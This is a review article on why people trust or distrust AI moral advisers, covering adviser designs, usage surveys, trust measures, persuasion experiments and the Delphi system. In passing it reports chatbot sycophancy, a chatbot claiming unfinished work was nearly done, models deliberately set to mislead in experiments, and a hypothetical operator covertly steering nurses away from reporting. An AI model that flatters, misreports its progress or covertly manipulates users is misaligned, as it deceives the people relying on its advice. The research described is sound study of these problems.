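# How people lose trust in AI ethical assistants: opacity, perceived bias and perceived manipulation

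## What AI ethical assistants are and what it means to trust them

An AI ethical assistant is an AI system that people use to think through what they ought to do. Philosophers have proposed several systems for this purpose alone, and researchers have built a few prototypes, but most people who want such help use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to produce text. Some users come to distrust what the chatbots tell them about right and wrong. They cannot find out why a chatbot gave a particular answer, or they see a political lean in it, or they suspect that someone is steering them, and sometimes they are correct.

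Suppose a nurse notices that a colleague signs for medication checks he has not done. He is a friend with a sick child at home, and as far as she knows, he has not harmed anyone. She describes the situation to a chatbot and asks whether to report him.

### Designs for a moral adviser

Later work usually starts from the design in Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that people fall short of standards they already hold. For example, a shopper who cares about animal welfare has no time to find out how the hens lived, and picks a box of eggs by its packaging. Software could help people meet their own standards. The user enters moral criteria, or answers questions from which the software works out a set of rules. The software then gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well each fits the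 criteria. If the nurse put patient safety first and loyalty second, the software might look up how often skipped checks lead to wrong doses, and rank reporting the problem to the ward manager above raising it privately.

The artificial adviser is modelled on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake in the outcome, feels no passion and is always consistent. Firth's observer gives verdicts that hold for everyone, while the adviser works out what a user ought to do given the principles that user has entered. Experts would add some basic filters so that the software never recommends killing or stealing, whatever the user's principles. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that this makes it unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is the right thing to do.

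Some of the advice will strike users as wrong, which proponents of these assistants count as a strength. A strict utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best total outcome, might learn that her principles require her to give away half her income. She can then change the principle, change her mind about the case, or settle on giving a third. She is working towards what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which principles and judgments about particular cases fit together.

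Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, doubt that many users would go to the trouble. Once the nurse has ranked her values, she only has to decide whether to take the advice. She need not understand how her values led to the recommendation, and without the software she might reason no better than before. She would also have little reason to question the values themselves, since a seemingly reliable machine has just based a decision on them. The worry is deference, which means adopting a view because the adviser recommends it rather than because of the reasons given for it.

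Their alternative starts with no list of values. The user gives the first answer and makes the final decision, and in between the assistant tests the answer, as Socrates did with the people he talked to. If the nurse writes that her colleague has harmed nobody, the assistant might ask how anyone would know. Lara and Deckers also want it to supply evidence, point out vague concepts and fallacies, set out the main positions in ethics, warn users who are short of sleep or food, and advise them on carrying out what they decide. Lara's later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, develops the idea into a proposal for a conversational bot called SocrAI.

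The Socratic assistant is supposed to favour no ethical theory, but it is unclear how neutral it could be. Experts in ethics would help to configure it. It could also push users towards common sense by prompting them to think again when they stray far from it.

Newer prototypes use language models. Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, divided a 20-step deliberation among several models, some of which generate counterarguments. They ran each of four versions 500 times, and the versions with several models scored higher on giving reasons than the simpler ones. But the scores came from the system's own models, not human ethicists, and whether the advice would help anyone is still unknown.

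A general chatbot follows none of these plans. It will question the nurse or apply her stated values if she asks it to. If she just tells her story, its response depends on how the developer trained the model and on any instructions from the operator, the organisation that runs the service. It also lacks the consistency that Giubilini and Savulescu wanted. Kim and Ahn point out that a second run on the same dilemma can produce a different judgment, with different reasons.

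### Who asks chatbots for moral guidance

Few figures cover moral questions alone, so much of the evidence concerns chatbot use or personal advice in general. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of US adults said in February 2026 that they use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% had used an LLM in the past week that May. The second figure is higher even though the question was stricter, so both are best treated as approximate. In the May survey, 43% of LLM users used the tools for major decisions.

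Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, 45% asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. The participants were not a sample of the public.

The number from chat logs is smaller because it counts conversations, and most conversations are about something else. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), roughly 6% of some 639,000 conversations from that March and April were mainly about what the user should do in their own life. Health, career, relationships and money made up 76% of these, and ethics was one of five topics that made up most of the rest. The share of conversations that include a moral question is probably larger than this suggests, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and the nurse's question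 could easily be filed under career.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, reports two surveys of 695 Americans in total, conducted in March and September 2025. The more often people prayed and went to services, the more often they asked a chatbot for moral advice, even though church leaders have warned against treating AI as an oracle. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. The link remained after controlling for age, education, income, social status and politics.

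A general habit of seeking moral advice accounted for most of the link between religious practice and consulting chatbots. Religious participants also sought moral advice more often from non-religious human and other sources. A belief that chatbots have authority on moral matters accounted for a smaller part of the link. The data are correlational, so they do not establish that religious practice leads anyone to consult a chatbot.

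Two polls by Barna, a firm that studies religion in America, had similar results, although spiritual advice is not quite the same as moral advice. In one, 30% of US adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. In the other, about a third of practicing Christians had used AI for spiritual guidance or questions about the Bible in the past month.

In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), several people said that AI helped them step back from their first emotional reaction to a dilemma. Others doubted that AI should have any part in shaping moral or religious beliefs.

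### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The nurse now has an answer on her screen: report him, but talk to him first.

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to an adviser because one expects it to be competent and well-intentioned. The nurse trusts the chatbot to the extent that she would stake a friendship, or a patient's safety, on what it tells her. Reliance is what she does with the advice: whether she follows it, or at least moves towards it. She might follow it with very little trust, because her shift starts in an hour and there is nobody else to ask. She might also trust it fully and then lose her nerve. Researchers therefore measure the two separately, typically with questionnaires for trust and changes of answer for reliance. (Philosophers often use "reliance" differently, for counting on something to behave predictably.)

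An adviser is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whatever people feel about it. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, stress that trust is the truster's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the adviser, and that either can exist without the other. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how much the adviser deserves it. If the chatbot is good at planning awkward conversations but bad at employment rules, a nurse with calibrated trust takes its suggestions for the talk with her friend but looks up the reporting deadline herself.

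Users calibrate their trust using evidence that can be misleading. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that a user may have good grounds for trusting an assistant that does not deserve it. The problem is worse with moral advice. The nurse can check a deadline, but no later event will settle whether loyalty should have counted for more.

Some philosophers think it is a category error to speak of trusting software. Trust involves expectations about someone's motives and commitments, and a program has none, so the nurse can rely on a chatbot as she relies on a thermometer but cannot trust it. Manzini and colleagues agree that a program has no motives, but reply that people can trust a system through those who built and checked it, and that many users experience the relationship as one of trust even though they know they are talking to a machine. Such users are vulnerable if somebody abuses that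 trust. A chatbot is also far less predictable than a thermometer, so reliance in the philosophers' sense does not fit it well either. A "well-intentioned" assistant can then mean one whose design and training serve the user's interests.

Competence trust is the expectation that an adviser can do the job. Alignment trust is the expectation that the adviser serves the user's values and interests. A user can have either kind of trust in the assistant or in its developer, so the nurse has four things to doubt.

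| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | It has the reporting rules wrong. | It is telling me what I want to hear. |
| The developer | They never tested it on questions like mine. | They want to keep me chatting. |

A better model would correct mistakes about the reporting rules, but it wouldn't reassure a nurse who thinks the company wants her to spend more time using the assistant. Manzini and colleagues imagine an assistant that may be excellent at booking holidays but favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access.

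In practice, people do seem to judge the product and the company separately. *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which draws on 2025 surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, reports that respondents around the world trusted their chatbots but not the companies producing them. Yet the company decides what the chatbot's training rewards, so doubts about its motives ought to carry over to the product at least a little. The hospital may also influence how the product behaves, if it licenses a model from a company and writes its own instructions for it.

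### Opacity, black-box moments and manipulation

Opacity is a user's inability to find out why a system answered as it did. It has three quite different sources.

One source of opacity is the model's computation, which consists of arithmetic on an enormous set of numbers that only specialists can interpret, and only in part. If the nurse asks the chatbot to explain itself, she gets more text, which may not match the computation that produced the answer. Another source is secrecy, where somebody knows the explanation but has not shared it. The operator may hide the system prompt, which contains its standing instructions to the chatbot, or swap the model without telling anyone. Manzini and colleagues add that developers know much more than users about what an assistant optimises for and which safety checks it has been through. Finally, the answer itself may give the nurse no reasons to weigh,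 as with "Yes, report him." The research system Delphi gave moral verdicts about as short as that.

Unreadable computation probably bothers users less than secrecy or missing reasons do. People can't read a friend's brain either, but they take advice from friends because friends give reasons when asked and their interests are more or less known. Secrecy and missing reasons are also easier to fix, since an operator can publish the instructions it gives a chatbot, and the chatbot can give reasons for its verdicts.

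A black-box moment is a point in a conversation at which the user cannot tell why the assistant answered, refused or changed its behavior. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. Suppose the nurse asks how to contact the nursing regulator and the chatbot declines to continue. She cannot tell whether a safety rule misfired, a different model took over the conversation, or the hospital, which runs the chatbot for its staff, instructed it to keep complaints in-house. The system was just as opaque before the refusal, but she had no reason to notice while it was being helpful.

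Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving the person reasons to weigh. If the hospital secretly instructed the assistant to talk staff out of going to the regulator, that is manipulation, even if the nurse finds the conversation warm and useful and suspects nothing. Perceived manipulation is a user's belief that the assistant is covertly steering them, whether or not it is. A nurse who blames the hospital when the cause was a misfiring safety rule perceives manipulation where there is none.

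Surveys can only measure perceived manipulation. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 22% of LLM users said they had felt manipulated. Some of them may have been mistaken, and the figure leaves out anyone a chatbot manipulated without their noticing.

### Distrusting good advice and trusting bad advice

The nurse can trust the chatbot too little or too much. It may rightly warn her that skipped checks will eventually hurt a patient, and she may dismiss the warning because it came from a machine. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the general tendency to prefer a human's advice to a machine's when the machine's is as good or better. Or the chatbot may go along with her wish to stay out of the matter, and she may say nothing and feel relieved.

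People who refuse a good assistant out of misplaced distrust lose the help it would have given them. Manzini and colleagues expect such refusals to be concentrated among older people and communities that earlier technologies have left worse off, which could widen existing inequalities. Misplaced trust leads people to rely on an assistant in matters where they cannot spot its mistakes, and to hand over private information that others may exploit.

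Chatbots do sometimes give bad advice. Anthropic's automated check found sycophancy (telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of good advice) in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. A user who became warier after one of those conversations would have had good reason. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 73% of LLM users followed AI recommendations at least sometimes, 66% checked answers against other kinds of source, and 51% had given up on a particular chatbot because it performed poorly or got things wrong. Those who judged that chatbot's performance correctly were better off trusting it less.

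## How trust in an AI adviser is measured

A researcher can measure the nurse's trust in her chatbot by asking her about it or by watching what she does with its advice. The two methods often give different results, and neither shows whether she trusts the chatbot as much as it deserves.

### Trust questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust in AI with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject use them. The most popular questionnaire predates today's chatbots and was designed for automated systems in general. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues presented it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), though researchers usually cite the 2000 journal version.

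The scale has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements are positive and five are negative. Many researchers flip the negative ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 ratings into one trust score.

Suppose the nurse finds the chatbot dependable but also suspects that the hospital has tampered with it. She rates every statement, positive and negative, a 6, and her score is 4.3. A colleague with no opinion rates every statement a 4 and scores 4.0. Their scores are almost the same, even though only the nurse is worried about the chatbot.

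Jian and colleagues thought a single score was enough because people who rated a system high on trust tended to rate it low on distrust. Scharowski and colleagues tested this on 1,485 people, who watched AI systems behave in trustworthy and untrustworthy ways. A single score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. The nurse would score high on both.

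An expert review, the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), points out that Jian and colleagues built their scale by testing single words and then turning them into statements, without reporting how they did so. They may never have tested the statements. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues report that the scale skews ratings upwards. An average a little above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system.

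The scale does pick up large differences. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), two samples of 270 Americans read short descriptions of AI applications, including a self-driving car and a virtual assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. The descriptions varied in how well the application performed or how fairly it treated the user. Scores for the good and bad versions always differed by at least one and a half standard deviations, and they correlated closely with people's stated intention to follow the system. But participants didn't use any of the applications, and they reported their intentions just after filling in the trust questionnaire, so the question about intention was almost another item on it.

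Other questionnaires start from a theory of why people trust one another, which divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Blincoe, Luczak-Roesch and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centric Literature on Trust for SfTI Veracity Spearhead*, describe ability as having the required skills, benevolence as wanting to do good, and integrity as having good values or character. Researchers can use separate items to record each judgment, since the nurse might agree that the chatbot knows the reporting rules, doubt that it is on her side, and have no idea whether it would give the same advice about a ward manager.

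Survey questions about benevolence are hard to interpret when they are about software, though. A nurse who agrees that "the system has my interests at heart" could be thinking of the chatbot's manner, the company that trained it or the hospital that runs it, and the researcher can't tell which from the answer.

### Moral trust and capacity trust

Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle's Multidimensional Measure of Trust has 16 items and produces two scores. Eight items on whether the adviser is ethical and sincere produce a moral trust score, and the other eight, on whether it is reliable and capable, produce a capacity trust score.

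Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, used the measure in an experiment on robot advisers. They recruited 555 people online to read a story in which a runaway train in a coal mine will kill four miners unless a repairman diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. The repairman asks his assistant for an opinion. The assistant, a human in some versions and a robot in others, advises him either to divert the train or to leave it alone. Participants then rated the assistant from 0 to 7.

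Moral trust averaged 4.41 for advice to act and 3.80 for advice not to act. It was higher for the human than for the robot (4.55 against 3.66). Capacity trust did not differ overall between the two, but among assistants who advised action, the robot scored higher than the human (5.15 against 4.66). So participants thought the robot was about as capable as the human but less moral. A single trust score would have shown only that they trusted the robot somewhat less.

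The capacity trust and moral trust scores are less separate than they sound. All the assistants had the same facts and none showed more skill than another, yet capacity trust fell from 4.91 to 4.03 when the assistant advised leaving the train alone, a bigger drop than in moral trust. Participants seem to have rated an adviser as less competent when they disliked its verdict. This is a problem for research on ethical assistants, because a low capacity score may just mean that the user disagrees.

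Starr and colleagues had to exclude many participants. Of those who read about a robot, 39% rejected the idea of blaming one, and others would not blame anybody for merely giving advice. The remaining participants were willing to treat a robot as a moral agent, so they may have granted it more moral trust than the public would. They also had nothing at stake, since nobody had to act on the robot's advice. It is therefore unclear how far their ratings reflect a willingness to be vulnerable to it.

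### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice often have people answer a question, show them an adviser's answer, and let them answer again. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the nurse rates her duty to report her colleague at 40 out of 100. The chatbot rates it at 80, and she settles on 60. She has moved 20 of the 40 points between her first rating and the chatbot's, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the chatbot and 1 if she had adopted its answer.

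The formula can't be used when the advice matches the first answer, because it would require dividing by zero. If the chatbot also says 40, the advice may still have had a large effect by making her sure of a view she held only tentatively. Near-matches can produce values that are hard to interpret. For example, with advice of 42 and a final answer of 50, the weight of advice is 5.

Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when the advice is far from the person's first estimate. The nurse scores 1.25 if she goes past the chatbot's 80 to 90, and −0.25 if she moves away from it to 30. Researchers often discard such scores or trim them to 0 and 1. This is convenient, but it loses important information in a study of distrust, because someone who moved away from the advice out of suspicion then looks the same as someone who ignored it.

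An average can also hide how individuals responded. A mean of 0.5 might come from ten nurses who each moved halfway toward the advice, or from five who adopted it and five who ignored it. And the measure doesn't suit yes-or-no questions, such as whether to report him at all, because a nurse can't move partway toward the advice.

Even a clean score of 0.5 can reflect more than trust. The nurse may have changed her answer because the chatbot reminded her of the patients, and she might have changed it just as much after reading the same point on a noticeboard. Researchers can separate trust from the effect of the reasons by giving some participants only the verdict and others the verdict with its reasons. They also need a group that answers twice without advice, since some people change their minds on a second look.

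### Belief shift

Belief shift is the difference between a person's ratings of a statement before and after a conversation. It does not require the adviser to name a number, so it suits conversations in which a chatbot argues for a position.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used a version of this measure for questions with two possible answers. Their scale runs from −100 (certain of A) to +100 (certain of B). Someone who starts 60% confident in A, talks to an assistant that argues for B, and ends 40% confident in B has moved from −60 to +40. Jones and colleagues halve that difference, which gives a shift of 50 points.

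The size of a belief shift depends heavily on how confident people already were in the adviser's answer. In the early conversations of one experiment, confidence moved 53 points towards the assistant's answer when the assistant disagreed with the participant, and 8 points away from it when the assistant agreed. Most participants in the second group were already nearly certain, so they could hardly move any closer. A study that includes many people who agree with the adviser from the start will therefore make it look less influential than it is. Researchers also usually measure belief shifts as soon as the conversation ends, which gives little evidence of how long they last.

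### Choosing an adviser and handing over the decision

Researchers can also offer the nurse a choice between the chatbot's advice and that of an experienced colleague. Her choice shows which she prefers, but not how much she trusts either, since she might think both are poor. The result also depends on who the human adviser is and whether she has seen either adviser make a mistake. This may partly explain why the literature on algorithm aversion is mixed. Jones and colleagues note that earlier work found people trusting computers too little in some circumstances and too much in others.

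Willingness to delegate is a more demanding test of trust, because the nurse would have to agree in advance to do whatever the chatbot decided. If she refused to let it book a holiday for her, distrust would be the obvious explanation, but she may refuse to let it make a moral decision because she believes she ought to make it herself, however good the adviser. Blincoe and colleagues describe studies by Bigman and Gray in which people did not trust machines to make moral decisions even when the outcome was favourable. Bigman and Gray suggested limiting the machine to giving advice as one remedy.

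People can also delegate without much trust. The nurse might hand the decision to a chatbot she thinks is mediocre, because then a bad outcome won't feel like her fault.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, a researcher has to know which advice was right.

Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user follows 72 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

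| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User follows | 72 | 15 |
| User rejects | 8 | 5 |

The user followed the adviser 87 times out of 100, and the adviser was right 80 times out of 100. Although these rates are close, she was only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, since she followed 90% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. The 15 wrong answers she followed are cases of over-reliance, and the 8 right answers she rejected are cases of under-reliance.

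She made 77 correct decisions by following 72 right answers and rejecting 5 wrong ones. She would have made 80 if she had always followed the adviser, because she also rejected 8 right answers. To do better than always following the adviser, a user has to reject more wrong answers than right ones, which is difficult when the adviser is usually right.

The table leaves out what she thought beforehand. If she would have given 60 of those 72 answers anyway, the adviser changed only 12 of them. Careful researchers therefore record the user's first answer and look closely at cases where the user and the adviser disagreed.

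### Moral questions without an answer key

Nobody can fill in that table for the nurse, because classifying her decision as over-reliance or under-reliance requires knowing whether she ought to report her friend, and thoughtful people disagree about that.

Researchers can let a panel of ethicists or a majority of the public decide which answers are right, but this measures agreement with the panel or the public. A nurse who rejected a chatbot's advice for a good reason that the panel had overlooked would be counted as relying on it too little. Researchers could instead use only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to cover up a deliberate overdose. But people rarely need advice about those cases, and an adviser that gets them right may still give poor advice on hard ones.

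A more promising substitute is sensitivity to bad reasons. Some participants read advice to report the colleague with a relevant reason, such as that skipped checks let dosing errors through. Others read the same advice with a poor reason, such as that he has been rude lately. If both groups move equally far towards reporting him, they are probably not weighing the reasons at all. The researcher only has to judge that rudeness is a bad reason to report him, which is much easier to agree on than whether he should be reported.

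Researchers can test both the adviser's consistency and the user's trust by describing the same case twice, changing only details that should not matter, such as the colleague's name or the order of the options. If the chatbot recommends reporting the colleague in one version and staying silent in the other, it has made a mistake, and a user with calibrated trust who sees both answers should trust it less. The test cannot detect an adviser that gives the same bad advice every time. Most users also ask only once, so they rarely see both answers.

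Researchers can still score the factual parts of moral advice, such as the reporting deadline, but accuracy on those gives little reason to accept the chatbot's view of how much loyalty should count.

### An assistant that is always wrong

Asking for moral advice is somewhat like taking a quiz without ever learning the correct answers. Jones and colleagues ran quizzes in which they either revealed the answers or didn't. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first three experiments, the assistant was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. The first four conversations gave it a track record, and in the last one it always disagreed with the participant.

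In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of students, one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the assistant's track record made no difference to how many it persuaded (90%, 88% and 89%, in the same order).

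The last question in both experiments was one that the student had been very unsure about, so a third experiment with 420 students made persuasion harder. The last question was now one that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of students it talked out of the right answer in conversation:

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
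|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The 67% is striking because those students had good evidence that the assistant was reliable. Their trust was well founded, but it still led them to give up a correct answer, so calibrated trust does not protect people when an adviser is wrong.

Students' questionnaire answers did not match their behaviour in these experiments. In the first, students rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them followed it. In the second, students without feedback noticed that the always-right assistant made fewer errors than the others, but they followed all three equally often. Measuring only reliance would have missed that they noticed this difference.

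Students also couldn't tell why the assistant kept getting things wrong. Those who had the always-wrong version with feedback gave nearly equal ratings to the possibilities that it was making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The second explanation was true, since GPT-4.5 could have answered correctly if the prompt had allowed it. The students' distrust was deserved, but many were probably unsure whether to blame the assistant's competence or its alignment.

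A fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of participants switched to GPT-5's answer and 50% to the human's. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these models and lose it only when they see evidence of failure.

It is unclear how much of this applies to ethics, where people hold stronger views and may be harder to persuade. The study's participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing extra for accuracy, and newer models have since replaced the two it tested. But the lack of feedback is, if anything, a bigger problem in ethics. Jones and colleagues point out that people may never get feedback on interpersonal and political matters.

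### Measuring trust without announcing it

People who know that a study is about trust may watch the adviser more closely than usual. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 participants that they were testing a new cybersecurity chatbot. Each participant completed five tasks to set up a work laptop, such as choosing a password and configuring the firewall, with the chatbot as their only source of information.

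After the third task, the researchers secretly swapped the chatbot's model. They had tuned one version of Llama 3.2 to give sound advice and another to give harmful advice, such as using a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock. Software recorded what participants did on the laptop. After each task, participants filled in a short questionnaire, which included a trust rating from 1 to 5 among questions about usability.

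Participants completed 16 of the 30 sabotaged tasks incorrectly. Some did so without believing the chatbot. Four participants followed its bad advice despite giving it very low ratings, while five others who gave it low ratings did not. One participant who knew nothing about firewalls followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". The nurse might also follow advice she doubted if her shift were about to start.

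The trust ratings sometimes reflected the accuracy of practical details rather than the quality of the advice. One participant's rating rose from 2 to 3 after the chatbot recommended turning off the screen lock, apparently because its directions to the settings menu were accurate. Similarly, a nurse might trust a chatbot's moral judgment because it found her the right form.

The study is small, and its design probably encouraged compliance. The laptop belonged to nobody, and the written tasks told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, so some of them may have been obeying the researchers. The measures of trust and behaviour were also not fully independent, because Lit and colleagues classified a rating of 3 as trust or distrust partly based on what the participant had done.

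### What users say would cost a chatbot their trust

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 299 American chatbot users to imagine learning that a chatbot had certain faults in how it handles information from the web. Of these users, 88% said their trust would fall if the chatbot did not favour claims that brought it closer to the truth, 83% if it did not favour reliable sources over unreliable ones, and 74% if it dropped a correct answer when a source contradicted it.

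These answers may overstate how people would react, because participants had just read each principle with an example, and few people will defend a chatbot that is indifferent to the truth. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested 13 models, including GPT-5, and found that they did little better than chance at favouring either true claims or reliable sources. Many of the people who said such faults would put them off were therefore probably already using chatbots that had them, since users cannot easily detect these faults when they see only the finished answer.

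Abandoning advice as soon as the user objects is the fault that the fewest people minded, but it is the easiest to notice. A nurse who objects to a chatbot's advice can see the chatbot back down. When the question is a moral one, it is harder to say whether the chatbot should have held firm, because her objection may have been a good one.

### Repeat use and the sense of agency

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, argue against treating repeat use as a sign of trust. In 2025 they studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users, through video diaries and long interviews in homes and offices. They argue that people come back because chatbots make them feel more capable of shaping their own lives, and that this feeling explains repeat use better than trust does.

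One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in much bigger ways, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student asked a chatbot for investment advice and got a made-up figure. He laughed it off and said his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

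Some of this fits the older picture quite well. A salesman in the study said he would accept a small chance of error if the consequences were minor, which is an ordinary decision to rely on something imperfect. The feeling of agency can also mislead. One musician valued the chatbot for reminding her of her good qualities, but a flattering assistant could produce the same feeling while giving bad advice. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory.

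The choice of participants also favours their conclusion. The study, which Google funded, recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so it would have missed anyone a bad failure had driven away. Rainie and Anderson's survey suggests that such people are common, though some of them may only have moved to another chatbot, as the salesman moved to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck.

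## Ask Delphi: moral verdicts without reasons

On 14 October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, put a system called Delphi online. Visitors to the Ask Delphi page typed in a situation and got back a moral judgment a few words long, with no reasons given. Delphi answered "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news". According to AI2 (2021), people entered millions of situations in the first few weeks and soon began sharing the worst answers on social media.

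### How Delphi worked

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built Delphi from a Google language model with 11 billion parameters that had extra training on common-sense questions (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). Moral judgment often depends on common sense. To identify what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, a model has to connect coins and sockets with electric shocks. The researchers then trained the model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations.

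The judgments came from paid crowdworkers, mostly educated white Americans. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including the forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was in the wrong. The approach follows the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments about particular cases and look for patterns in them. Jiang and colleagues also liked that it left less room for their own moral views than writing down principles would have.

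Each item in the Norm Bank pairs a situation with a judgment, without giving a reason for it. For some of the data, the researchers took the wording of the judgment from a handwritten list of phrases that matched its label, so "It's bad" carried no more information than the label "bad". Delphi learned to produce the same kind of verdict, without reasons.

On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. Delphi had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of data, while the other two were given no examples. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 82.8%. The score also measures agreement with one group of people, so it would be just as high if those people were wrong.

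Delphi handled some added details well. It judged "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this ability. When extra detail changed people's judgments, Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction, and about three-quarters of the time they also matched the size of the change.

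### Verdicts that changed with the wording

Visitors found details that Delphi handled badly. In the AI Weirdness blog post *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo*, Delphi rated stealing the giraffe as wrong, but okay "if it's a really awesome giraffe". It rated turning the planet into paperclips as bad, but ok "if the humans technically asked me to". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* uses the example of buying Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi rated spending $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful.

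Saving a child is a reason to kill a bear, but a giraffe being awesome is not a reason to steal it, even though "awesome" sounds favourable. Delphi seems to have learned that extra detail often changes a verdict without reliably learning which details should. Jiang and colleagues mention a similar case, "performing genocide if it creates jobs". A person would weigh the jobs against the deaths and see that the deaths matter far more, whereas Delphi had no separate step for weighing one part of a situation against another.

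The short verdicts made such mistakes hard to spot. If Delphi had explained that a really awesome giraffe deserves a better home, anyone would have seen the problem. But "It's okay" looks the same whether the model has responded to something important or to an irrelevant adjective. Visitors could only find out by entering a reworded version and comparing the two verdicts.

The shared examples can't show how often Delphi failed, because people passed on the funniest and most offensive results from millions of attempts. To measure one kind of failure more systematically, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, and about 6% of those about groups such as poor, homeless or wealthy people. When they changed "have the right" to "should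 have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%.

Press coverage of Delphi was harsh. *The AI oracle of Delphi* (The Verge, 2021) called the system's moral advice "dubious" and took the project to show why nobody should trust software with moral questions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists a Futurism headline that called Delphi "Super Racist".

After complaints, AI2 changed how the page presented Delphi's answers. At first, according to The New York Times' *Can a machine learn morality?* (2021), a question about having an abortion returned "Delphi says: you should." AI2 replaced "says" with "speculates", described Delphi as a research prototype, and warned against using its outputs as advice. Soon visitors also had to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking anything.

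### The case against averaging moral judgments

Most of this criticism was about particular outputs, but Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the whole enterprise in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argue that a model of this kind is "unsafe at any accuracy". They published a first version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), about a month after Delphi's launch.

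Talat and colleagues mainly object that Delphi prescribes conduct, although Delphi's researchers presented it as a model of what people think. A survey finding that most Americans think it rude to ignore a friend's phone call describes their views, whereas someone who tells you that ignoring the call is rude is making a moral judgment. Delphi's page gave verdicts on situations that no survey had covered, and Talat and colleagues consider such verdicts prescriptive even when a disclaimer appears next to them.

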